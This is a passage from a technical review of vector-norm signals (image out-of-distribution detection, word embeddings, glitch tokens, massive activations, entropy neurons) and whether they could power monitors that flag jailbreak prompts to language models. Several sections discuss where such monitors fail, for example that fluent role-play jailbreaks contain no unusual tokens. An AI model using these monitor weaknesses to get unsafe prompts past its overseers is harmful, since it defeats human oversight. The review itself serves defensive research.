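The detector had trouble with SwinV2 because images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. To confirm this, Müller and Hein rescaled the features of the unfamiliar NINCO images and left the ImageNet features alone. The detector caught every NINCO image when they doubled the norms and missed every one when they halved them. It also missed them all when the multiplier was zero, which turned every NINCO image into the same vector of zeros. The detector treated everything near the origin as familiar, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that features form tight clusters around class means.

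This also explains the method's failure on black and single-colour pictures, which contain little variation and so tend to activate a network weakly and produce short vectors. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of simple synthetic images and counted a failure whenever more than 10% of a set went undetected. The detector failed on 5 sets with a ConvNeXtV2 model, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a ViT. A score that flags low norms should do well on these images but would do badly on many natural ones, because NINCO photographs often had higher norms than ImageNet photographs, the reverse of what Park and colleagues' theory predicts.

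Müller and Hein's fix is to divide every feature vector by its norm before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. After that, none of the three models failed on any of the synthetic sets. Miss rates on NINCO changed as follows:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Norm kept | Norm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 84.5% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
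| ViT-B, "augreg2" training | 85.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| Average of 44 models | 84.4% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

Over five test sets, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the 44 models improved.

Discarding the norm also helped a different kind of detector, which estimates how probable a feature vector is. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat that gets a low probability only because its vector is unusually long. When the estimator was trained on normalised vectors, its probabilities still correlated strongly with the original norms. So the direction of that classifier's feature vectors already contained much of the information in the norm.

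### Why the results disagree

Park and colleagues use a norm as the score, while in Müller and Hein's detector the norm distorts a distance. A norm can be useful as a score and still harm a detector based on distance, so part of the disagreement is only apparent. But the two groups also disagree about whether unfamiliar images have lower norms at all, and the answer seems to depend mostly on the training recipe.

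Müller and Hein say that the earlier findings came mostly from simple networks with a lot of over-training. Park and colleagues' results fit this, since the plain L1 norm had an AUROC of 0.924 on CIFAR-10 and 0.580 on ImageNet. The two ViT-B models in the table allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights. For the final stage of training, the second used a different learning rate and different image alterations. It became slightly more accurate, but its norms varied much more and its miss rate was more than twice as high. In T2FNorm, a change in training instead improved the separation, raising the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar norms from 1.13 to 6.01 with the same architecture and data.

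How the norm is measured also matters. On the same four ImageNet test collections, Yu and colleagues' FeatureNorm had an AUROC of 0.916 with ResNet-50, while Park and colleagues' plain norm had 0.580. The two experiments differ in how the network was trained, which block the researchers measured, and whether they averaged over the image first, so it isn't clear which difference caused the gap.

### What carries over to language models

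None of these experiments used text. An image counted as unfamiliar if it belonged to none of the classifier's categories. Language models have no such list of categories for their inputs, and a jailbreak can consist entirely of ordinary English. Mahalanobis monitors for language models therefore need a different reference set, such as a sample of benign prompts.

Park and colleagues' theory requires only that training make the network distinguish between inputs, which next-token prediction does, so the classes needn't be meaningful. However, their proof assumes a plain stack of ReLU layers without attention or normalisation. The negative-aware norm wouldn't help much. Entries in a residual stream are almost never exactly zero, so dividing by the number of non-zero entries is nearly the same as dividing the L1 norm by a constant, and the L1 norm is the version that failed on ImageNet.

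The T2FNorm results are more encouraging. Language models also normalise their last activation during training, and a monitor can read it before that step, so its norm might be informative for the same reason. But the T2FNorm evidence comes from small photographs and convolutional networks, and in language models other things also affect the norm, such as the huge activations on the first token.

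The other components also give some reason to worry. Hassan and colleagues found that several detectors that worked on older networks failed on models with layer normalisation and smoother activation functions, which most language models also have in some form. One of them, SCALE, missed 24.8% of unfamiliar images on ResNet-50 and 97.6% on Swin-B. Its AUROC on Swin-B was 0.285, so it usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

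Averaging norms over a prompt's many tokens hides peaks, just as averaging a channel over an image does. The DAVIS results suggest also trying the spread or the maximum over tokens, which could help detect instructions hidden in a long document. The detector would have to exclude the first token, whose norm is usually the largest.

Yu and colleagues' way of choosing a layer could be adapted to text by shuffling the words of benign prompts and picking the layer where the norms change most. I expect this would favour layers that react to gibberish suffixes, since shuffled text looks more like those than like a fluent role-play prompt. Müller and Hein found that natural unfamiliar images often had higher norms than familiar ones and synthetic images had lower ones, so a norm score for prompts may need both an upper and a lower threshold.

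## Studies of word and token embeddings

A language model's embedding table is fixed after training, so a token starts from the same vector in every prompt. This makes embedding norms easier to study than activation norms, because researchers can compare a token's norm directly with how often the token appears in text and which words appear around it.

### Norm and information gain

Skip-gram with negative sampling, a method from 2013, learns one vector per word by training a model to tell the word's real neighbours in a text from words drawn at random. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, showed that the squared norm of such a vector tracks the word's information gain, meaning how far the words around it differ from average text. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

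KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) · log( p(w′|w) / p(w′) )

Here p(w′) is the share of word w′ in the whole text, and p(w′|w) is its share among the neighbours of w. Suppose a language has three words, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the shares among a word's neighbours are the same, that word's KL divergence is 0. If they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.84.

In text8, a corpus of 17 million words from Wikipedia, "the" has a divergence of 0.04, because it can appear next to almost anything. "Dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, appears in far fewer contexts and has a divergence of 10.31.

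The derivation starts from what training aims for. Besides its main vector u, each word has a second vector v for its role as a neighbour. If training succeeds perfectly, the vectors satisfy

p(w′|w) = ν q(w′) exp(u_w · v_w′)

where q is the distribution of the random words and ν is the number of them per real neighbour. The vector u_w therefore determines the whole distribution of neighbours. Suppose another vector, u₀, gives the distribution of average text in the same way. The divergence is zero when u_w equals u₀ and can never be negative, so near that point it grows with the square of the distance, like the height of a bowl near its lowest point:

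2 KL(w) ≈ (u_w − u₀)ᵀ G (u_w − u₀)

G is the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors. It gives more weight to differences in directions where those vectors vary a lot, since differences in those directions change the predicted neighbours most. Training doesn't produce u₀, so Oyama and colleagues replace it with the frequency-weighted average of the word vectors. The right-hand side is then the squared norm of the word's vector after subtracting that average and multiplying the result by the square root of G.

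The formula gives "the" an adjusted norm of about 0.28 and "dicrostonyx" 4.5. But the approximation is only good for small divergences, so the experiments matter more than the derivation. On text8, the slope of the relationship was 1.38, while the theory predicts 1. When Oyama and colleagues estimated u₀ from "the", "of" and "and" instead, the slope was 0.91. Even the unadjusted squared norm was nearly proportional to the divergence, with an R² of 0.83 among words that occur more than 1,000 times.

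Word frequency complicates this result. If a word occurs ten times and we count ten words on either side, it has only 200 neighbours. Their distribution will look unusual even if they are a random sample of the text, so rare words get a high divergence by chance. Oyama and colleagues estimated this error by shuffling the corpus ten times, which removes any real pattern in a word's neighbours, and averaging the divergence that remained. They then subtracted this average. Retraining the vectors on shuffled text would have taken too much computation, so for norms they subtracted the value that only 3% of words of similar frequency fall below.

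Proper nouns tend to appear in narrower contexts than verbs, so they should have longer vectors. The raw squared norm separated the two with an AUROC of 0.656, and the correction raised this to 0.842. A monitor that uses raw norms would partly measure how rare the words are.

### Other objectives reverse the sign

Skip-gram gives "the" a short vector, although the training-record argument predicts that the most common words should have the longest ones. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, explain that the sign depends on how the training objective handles word frequency. They compare two models of the probability of a word w in a context c:

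p(w|c) ∝ exp(w · c)  or  p(w|c) ∝ p(w) exp(w · c)

In the second formula, which describes skip-gram, p(w) already accounts for the word's overall frequency, so the vector only has to encode how the context changes the word's probability. Context changes the probability of "the" little, so its vector can be short.

In the first formula, the vector also encodes the word's frequency. If a word scores +1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half, the exponentials of its scores average 1.54. Tripling the vector's length changes the scores to +3 and −3 and raises the average to 10.07. A longer vector therefore makes a word more common overall, and the squared norm grows with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The usual softmax cross-entropy loss of language models belongs to this family, and Yokoi and colleagues report that frequent, uninformative words have longer vectors in such models.

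Processing the vectors after training can also change the pattern. Whitening shifts and rescales a set of vectors so that they average zero and vary equally in every direction. Yokoi and colleagues applied it to the GloVe word vectors and looked at the 500 most frequent words. The rarer and more informative of these words had longer vectors when each word was weighted by its frequency, but not when every word counted equally.

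These formulas describe the vector of the word being predicted. Many language models have a separate table for input tokens, whose norms have to be measured. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured these norms in four current open models and estimated token frequencies from 540 megabytes of public text. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median norm rises from 0.78 for tokens with a frequency of about one in 180 million to 1.11 at about one in 5,600, then falls to 1.05 for the most common tokens. Qwen3.5-9B has the same vocabulary, but its norms peak at much rarer tokens, about one in 180,000, and are well below the peak for the most common tokens. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the norm rises with frequency over the whole range. A middling norm can therefore belong to a rare token or a very common one, depending on the model.

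### Tokens the model never learned

Very low norms are much easier to interpret. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training the model, often from different text, by repeatedly merging pairs of symbols that often appear next to each other. A string can therefore be common in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the model's training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single token in the GPT-2 vocabulary. Such "glitch tokens" can make a model produce nonsense or repeat the wrong word. A single document illustrating very long variable names in Java gave StarCoder2, a family of code models, several useless tokens.

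*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find under-trained tokens from a model's weights. An input vector receives a gradient only when its token appears in the training text. Otherwise only weight decay, if the developers use it, changes the vector. If each step shrinks an unused vector by 0.01%, then 50,000 steps leave 0.7% of its length. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its initial length, which is usually small. The first indicator is therefore the norm of the input vector.

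Land and Bartolo's other indicators measure how far each token's output vector is from the average output vector of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders. They compute both cosine and Euclidean distance. Every training step changes all the vectors in the output table, because the softmax lowers the scores of all the wrong tokens. Tokens that are never the right answer get pushed the same way and end up with similar directions. Land and Bartolo rank tokens by cosine distance when a model uses one table for both input and output, and by input norm otherwise.

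They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, leaving out tokens that ordinary text can't produce and fragments of characters. Three prompts tried to get the model to repeat the token. One of them, for example, showed a device that repeats its input exactly, followed by about twenty examples of it doing so. Land and Bartolo counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. They covered 24 open models, including these:

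| Model | Indicator | Tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | cosine distance | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| Gemma 2B | cosine distance | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| GPT-J 6B | input norm | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | input norm | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | input norm | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | input norm | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | input norm | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

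The method always tests about 2% of the vocabulary, however many bad tokens there are, so a low share doesn't mean that the indicator failed. GPT-NeoX has few bad tokens because its developers built its vocabulary from the model's own training data, whereas GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text.

OLMo v1.7 allowed a better check because its training data is public. The norm correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in training. Land and Bartolo ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191 as bad. Of these, 175 (92%) were among the 993 tokens with the lowest norms, about 2% of the vocabulary. The distances did about equally well on this model, with 177 to 179 confirmed tokens. On Mistral 7B, there were 63 confirmed tokens with cosine distance and 53 with the norm.

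The norm indicator depends on how developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output table instead.

### Current models

The indicator still works on models from 2025 and 2026. Zhang and colleagues examined the 256 tokens that each represent a single byte. Thirteen of these bytes can't occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. In all four models, exactly those 13 had norms far below the ordinary range for non-ASCII bytes. Qwen3.8-27B also has 243 spare rows in its embedding table that no input can select. Their median norm is 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens.

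The post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes a similar gap in gpt-oss, where about 936 tokens have norms clustered around 2, far below the rest. OpenAI's newer models use the same vocabulary, so the open model's weights can reveal tokens that the closed models handle poorly. When asked to repeat one such token, the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word in Malayalam.

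Developers can use the same signal to improve a vocabulary. *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) selects low-norm tokens for replacement when adapting a model to summarise specialised texts.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) define glitch tokens by behaviour alone, counting any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or give the character length of. This definition covers 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary and 17.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's, far more than the 0.1–1% that Land and Bartolo typically confirmed.

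Many of these tokens have probably had plenty of training. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3 to spell "ispiele", a fragment of the German word for "examples". The model output "e-x-i-m-p-l-e", so it had evidently learned what the fragment means. There is no reason to expect such a token to have a low norm.

### Reading the layers instead

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) looks for glitch tokens in a model's intermediate layers. The method tests a random tenth of the vocabulary with a repetition prompt and labels each token as normal or glitchy. For each of these tokens, it records the attention weights and the values inside the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) in selected later layers. It compresses these to 75 numbers and trains a classifier on them. The method uses the classifier to screen the rest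 of the vocabulary, then checks every flagged token with the repetition prompt.

Across five models, GlitchProber found 64% of the glitch tokens, compared with 27% for GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters in the embedding table. GlitchProber's precision was 100%, but only because of its final check. Without that check, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from an average of 0.86 to 0.52. The comparison did not include Land and Bartolo's norm indicator, and the two studies define glitch tokens too differently to compare their published figures. For Llama 2 7B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 tokens, while GlitchProber's repetition prompt identified 6,425 in the chat version of the model.

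In Llama 2, the differences between glitch and normal tokens were largest in the later layers. GlitchProber uses patterns across many values, so this doesn't show that the norms there were unusual. A short embedding may not stay short, because the first blocks can add outputs much longer than the original vector.

### Use against jailbreaks

Finding under-trained tokens is the clearest practical success in using a norm to detect anomalous input, but the method checks a vocabulary once, in advance. A service could keep the resulting list and flag any prompt that contains a listed token, with very little computation. This might catch some optimised suffixes, because an automated search can choose any token. Land and Bartolo note that several of Llama 2's under-trained tokens had already appeared in research on strings that steer a model's output, but they don't report what share of attacks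 contain under-trained tokens.

A role-play jailbreak written in ordinary words contains none of these tokens. The embedding of "kill" is the same in "kill the process" as in "kill the neighbour", and reordering a prompt's tokens doesn't change the average of their embedding norms.

Embedding norms can fail to flag even very unfamiliar text, such as a soup recipe in Amharic, which would be hard for Qwen3.8 to read. The model has few tokens for Amharic, so about 45% of the tokens in Amharic text are single bytes. These bytes also encode rare Chinese characters and emoji, so they appeared often enough in training to have normal norms. Their median norm in Qwen3.8-27B is 1.07, slightly above that of ordinary tokens.

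## Norms inside language models on ordinary text

A token's embedding is the same in every prompt, but from the first layer onwards the token's activation also depends on the text before it. On ordinary text, the norm of that activation varies with the layer, with the token's position in the prompt, and with how the model adjusts its confidence. A monitor has to allow for these variations before treating an unusual norm as a warning.

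### Growth with depth

In GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, the average norm grows by about 4.5% a layer, or roughly eightfold over the model's 48 layers. Many other models of that generation also show long stretches of steady growth, though in some models from the research group EleutherAI the norm falls across some layers.

One explanation for the growth is that it lets a model overwrite old information. To delete something that an earlier layer wrote, a block would have to add exactly the opposite vector to the residual stream. But the block reads only a normalised copy of the stream, which makes the right length for that vector hard to compute. It is easier to write new information with a slightly larger norm than the old. At 4.5% growth per layer, what one layer writes falls to half its original share of the stream after 16 layers and a quarter after 32.

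This growth seems to be built into GPT-2 XL's weights. Its attention weights grow from layer to layer at about the same rate as its attention outputs. When its feed-forward blocks received random vectors of a fixed size, their outputs also grew at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43. The match is only partial, because the random vectors produced much larger outputs than real activations did.

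*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) notes that the norm of the residual stream can be expected to grow somewhat with depth in any pre-norm transformer, because nothing rescales the running sum. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) points out that the norm is bounded in models that normalise after each block.

When norms grow by 4.5% per layer, the last 16 of 48 layers contribute about 57% of a norm score averaged over all layers. Dividing each norm by the typical norm at its layer before averaging prevents this imbalance.

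The extra length of the activations may carry little information about the text. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* tests this with probes that reconstruct the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. At the best layer, probes trained on raw activations recovered 77.6% of the links, and those trained on normalised activations recovered 77.4%. The difference averaged half a percentage point across all layers and exceeded 1.5 points only in the deepest layers, where norms grow sharply.

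### The first token

A few tokens have activations with much larger norms than the rest, because a handful of entries in each activation are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. Researchers call these entries massive activations, and the first token of a text nearly always has them.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how extreme activation values arise in seven open models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks adds these values to a few entries of the first token's activation. Later blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those entries, so the extreme values persist until block 62 adds nearly equal and opposite ones. In Qwen3 8B, they appear at block 14 of 72 and disappear in the last few blocks. A monitor that reads a middle layer of these models will measure an enormous norm at the first token, while one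 that reads the final activation may measure nothing unusual.

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so an attention block can only multiply the token's own normalised activation by a matrix that is the same for every prompt. In the early layers, this turns the activation of almost any first token towards one particular direction.

A feed-forward block then amplifies that direction. The block computes pairs of weighted sums of its input, passes one sum of each pair through a smooth gating function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. If both sums grow tenfold, their product grows about a hundredfold. In the block that creates massive activations, a few entries of the output depend on very large weights, so an input in that direction produces huge values in just those entries.

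Sun and colleagues put every token in each model's vocabulary in first position to see how much the token's identity matters. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations there, but they rarely did in other positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. These resemble the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo looked for. Some full stops and newlines also develop massive activations, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves and so behave like a first token.

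Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. Sun and colleagues assume that the gating function passes its input on almost unchanged. This was approximately true in only one of the six models Mao and colleagues checked. They found that a single entry of the feed-forward block's input controls the effect, such as entry 894 of 2,048 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one text of five random tokens, this entry was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 for the other four.

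Mao and colleagues then fed the block random vectors. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest value into entry 894, but not when they moved it into entry 0 or entry 1,742. In both accounts, the output grows roughly with the square of the trigger, and the meaning of the prompt has no effect.

The resulting vector also depends very little on the prompt. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared inputs from several tasks in Qwen3-4B. Once the massive activation had appeared, the first token's norm and direction barely changed across the middle layers or between inputs.

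Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's activation can't depend on anything that comes after it. If a chat service starts every prompt with the same marker, the first token has the same norm whatever the user then asks, and that norm can't help flag a jailbreak.

The size of massive activations depends heavily on how developers build and train the model. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one choice at a time:

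| Change from the standard recipe | Largest entry | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 520 | 9.8 |
| A squashing function (tanh) on each entry instead of normalisation | 153 | 10.0 |

The largest entry varied by a factor of 80 while perplexity barely changed. A gate on the attention outputs, controlled by the current activation, also nearly eliminated the extreme values, so a model can work without them.

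*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reaches a similar conclusion by modifying existing models. It replaces the normalisation layers of GPT-2 models one at a time with multiplication by a constant, training the models a little further after each replacement. In GPT-2 Medium with normalisation, the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600, mostly in layer 3. Without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, much closer to the norms of other tokens.

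The modified GPT-2 Medium predicted text almost as well as a control model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation, with a loss of 2.76 compared with 2.74. The training included a penalty on uneven norms, but the first token's norm also became ordinary in runs without that penalty.

### What an average over tokens measures

The simplest norm score averages over all the tokens in a prompt, and one enormous first token can distort it badly. Suppose the first token has a norm of 3,000 and every other token has a norm of 100. A prompt of 20 tokens then has an average norm of

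(3,000 + 19 × 100) / 20 = 245

while a prompt of 200 tokens has an average of 114.5. The tokens after the first are equally long in both prompts, so the score is only measuring prompt length. Leaving out the first token gives 100 in both cases, and so does taking the median, which would also cope with an occasional long newline.

The effect can be larger in real models than in this example. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that the first token's norm peaks at 310 times the usual level in Llama 3.1 8B and at 11 times in Gemma 3 12B. At 310 times, the first token would supply 61% of the total norm of a 200-token prompt.

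Gahtan and colleagues studied how similar a model's layers are to one another. They averaged activations over the tokens of each of 10,000 passages and compared sixteen models with a theoretical reference value. Only Gemma 3 12B was above the reference, by about 17%. Leaving out the first token of each passage was enough to put Gemma below the reference, like the other models. Scaling every token's activations to the same norm before averaging had the same effect. Four such corrections put Gemma between 27% and 42% below the reference.

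A score that tracks prompt length can seem to detect something useful. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tried to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would be correct, before the model wrote any code. Prompt length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.657.

In the invented example above, the average norm falls steadily as prompts get longer, so it ranks prompts exactly by length and would have about the same AUROC as length on these tasks. Someone who reported only the norm might conclude that it measures the model's uncertainty. A study of norms needs to test whether its result holds after removing the effect of length, as Di Cicco did for his probe. The probe used the whole activation of the last prompt token and reached an AUROC of 0.881, and it still reached 0.842 after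 he removed the linear effect of length from each entry.

### Neurons that add length to lower confidence

Leaving out the first token removes the largest distortion, but the norms of the other tokens can still change for reasons that have nothing to do with anomalies, including one directly related to confidence.

Each feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, and each active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active it is. In the last layer, most neurons raise or lower the scores of particular next tokens. The confidence-regulating neurons described earlier, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), instead add long vectors in directions that the unembedding almost ignores. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding almost ignores about a dozen of the 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues call these neurons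 entropy neurons because they control the prediction's entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

An entropy neuron works through the final normalisation layer, which rescales the last activation to a standard length. That activation is the sum of a part that the unembedding turns into scores and a perpendicular part that has no effect on the scores. If the first part has length 5 and the second has length 0, the first part keeps all of the standard length after normalisation. If the neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 12, the whole activation has length √(25 + 144) = 13, so the first part keeps only 5/13 of the standard length and every score shrinks to 5/13 of its former value.

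In the earlier example, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.77, 0.38 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. The same token is still the most likely, but by a much smaller margin.

In this case the model is less confident when its activations are longer, whereas in the image classifiers of Park and colleagues longer vectors went with more confidence. The difference comes from the language model's final normalisation layer, which those classifiers don't have.

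The total length still isn't enough to determine how confident the model is. An activation with a readable part of 12 and an ignored part of 5 also has a norm of 13, but its readable part keeps 12/13 of the standard length and gives a sharp prediction. To estimate confidence from these lengths, a monitor would have to measure the two parts separately, which requires the activation's direction.

#### Testing the mechanism

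Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing a neuron at its average activity and measuring how much the model's loss changed. They did this twice for each neuron, once letting the normalisation layer respond to the new length of the activation and once holding the layer's divisor at its original value. If a neuron acts mainly through the length, the effect should be much smaller when the divisor is held fixed.

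Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons, using 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured each neuron's effect twice, once with the layer-norm divisor free to change and once with it fixed. The two results were about the same for the random neurons but differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the divisor was fixed. The team also found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

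The GPT-2 models without normalisation provide a separate check. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* identifies three neurons of this type in GPT-2 Medium. Fixing them at their average activity raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without normalisation. That version was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original.

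#### When these neurons are active

Entropy neurons seem to limit the loss from confident mistakes. In one passage, GPT-2 Small wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes", and one entropy neuron became active and reduced the loss. On average, this neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses on wrong ones.

The same neuron also responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of web text and repeated them, so the model could predict the second half by copying the first. The model became much more confident in the second half, and the neuron counteracted this. When they capped its activity at the average from the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

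This makes the norm hard to interpret even when the mechanism is clear. The neuron lowers confidence wherever it is active, but on repeated text it is active because the model would otherwise be extremely confident. Even with the neuron active, the model is more confident in the second half of the text than in the first. Across a collection of texts, a larger norm caused by this neuron could therefore be associated with predictable passages, even though the neuron makes each prediction less certain.

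Models can also lower their confidence without this mechanism. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that change the token scores directly, shifting predictions toward each token's overall frequency. A monitor that measured extra length in the ignored directions would miss these neurons.

#### Norms and entropy in newer models

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between the norm and the entropy of the final output in Qwen3 models, so here too larger norms went with less certain predictions. Norms were also higher in "thinking" mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the norm stayed higher throughout the generated text.

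The sign matches the effect of entropy neurons, but they can't be the direct cause at that layer. The neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied are in the final layer, and Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. The comparison between modes is also limited because the two modes produce different text. Reasoning contains more hesitation, intermediate results and changes of plan than a short answer, and any of these might affect the norm. A threshold set on ordinary answers could flag harmless reasoning as anomalous.

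### Norms and wrong answers

A model can be uncertain about its wording and still give the right answer, or be confidently wrong, so norms that track uncertainty may not predict errors. Most studies relevant to predicting errors combine norms with other signals.

*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) reports one of the more careful comparisons. Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from six public datasets, in one setting from memory and in another with supporting passages in the prompt. A larger model judged the answers, and human annotators agreed with 98% of its labels in a sample of 100.

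Liu and colleagues trained detectors on four groups of signals:

- the full activation at layer 17
- the probabilities of the tokens in the answer
- what each attention and feed-forward block added to the stream
- how attention was spread over the question, the passages and the answer

For each block, the third group contains the norm, or length, of the vector that the block added and how much that vector raised the score of the token that the model went on to write. With two blocks in each of 32 layers, this gives 128 numbers per token, half of them norms.

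The full activation was by far the best of the four single signals. The table shows the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. The last column gives results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the detectors were not trained on.

| Signals used | From memory | With passages | Natural Questions, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation only | 0.834 | 0.929 | 0.795 |
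| The other three groups together | 0.832 | 0.910 | 0.754 |
| Best combination | 0.839 | 0.932 | 0.814 |

A detector using token probabilities, block contributions and attention together nearly matched one using the full activation on familiar kinds of question, but fell further behind on the new collection. Adding these signals to the full activation helped a little. Each of the weaker signals was right on a third to a half of the cases that the activation-only detector got wrong, so they contain some separate information. It is unclear how much of that information comes from the norms, because the group of signals that includes them also includes the changes in score.

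The detectors relied mostly on the answer, which isn't available to a monitor that has to act before the model replies. When Liu and colleagues removed the answer tokens and retrained the detectors, the AUROC fell by about 0.02 with passages and 0.01 without them. Removing the question or the passages lowered it by at most 0.006.

#### Norms inside attention

Norms can also be measured inside attention heads. Each head computes a "value" vector for every token and sums these vectors, weighting each by the attention its token receives. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the attention pattern to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The signal was concentrated in tokens that received a lot of attention and had value vectors with unusually large norms. These tokens dominate the head's output, so the model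 may be relying on its general expectations instead of the text in its context. The paper's detector, SinkProbe, did better than earlier methods on most of the models and benchmarks tested.

This is the most promising use of a norm in this group of studies, but it does not support the usual kind of norm score. The long value vectors were informative in combination with heavy attention. In a pre-norm model, the head also reads a normalised copy of the activation, so the length of a value vector depends only on the activation's direction.

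#### Signals from a different model

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in One Round*, try to predict whether a model's answer is correct when users cannot access the model's activations. They give the question and the answer to BERT, a small language model from 2018, and compute 70 features from BERT's final activations. One is the norm of the average activation. Most of the others describe how smoothly the activations change from token to token and how far apart they are. A classifier trained on these features and a separate embedding of the text predicted correctness better than several established methods.

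BERT didn't write the answer, so its norms can reflect only properties of the text, such as style or topic, and not whether the original model was unsure. Since such features still work, studies that read the original model should be treated with caution, because they may be picking up the same properties. Liu and colleagues similarly found that classifiers given only the text came within a few points of their detector on familiar datasets, though they did much worse on the hardest new ones.

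#### Hard problems and wrong attempts

Problem difficulty could also explain a link between norms and errors. If hard problems lead to both larger norms and more mistakes, the norm will predict mistakes across a set of problems, but it may not predict which of two attempts at the same problem is right. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning, and treats problem difficulty and the amount of text the model may write as confounds to separate from the quality of the reasoning. For the first 512 tokens of each attempt, it records the norm of the last activation, the change from one token to the next, and several measures of entropy and surprise.

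In jailbreak detection, the corresponding confounds are topic, format and prompt length. A persona prompt of several hundred words will differ from a one-line question in all three, and any of them could cause a difference in norm.

### Unfamiliar text

None of these experiments directly tests whether unfamiliar text has unusual norms. Natural Questions was new to the detectors of Liu and colleagues, but ordinary questions are familiar to a language model. The rare characters that Sun and colleagues identified are unfamiliar, and they did not develop the usual massive activation at the start of the input. But in a chat prompt they would come after the opening marker, where hardly any token develops one.

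*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* provides an accidental hint. It describes a version of GPT-2 XL that was retrained without normalisation on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and then tested on The Pile, a more varied collection. Some passages in The Pile contain tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters left over from formatting. Including these passages raised the retrained model's average loss from 2.40 to 130, but the original model's only from 2.37 to 2.44.

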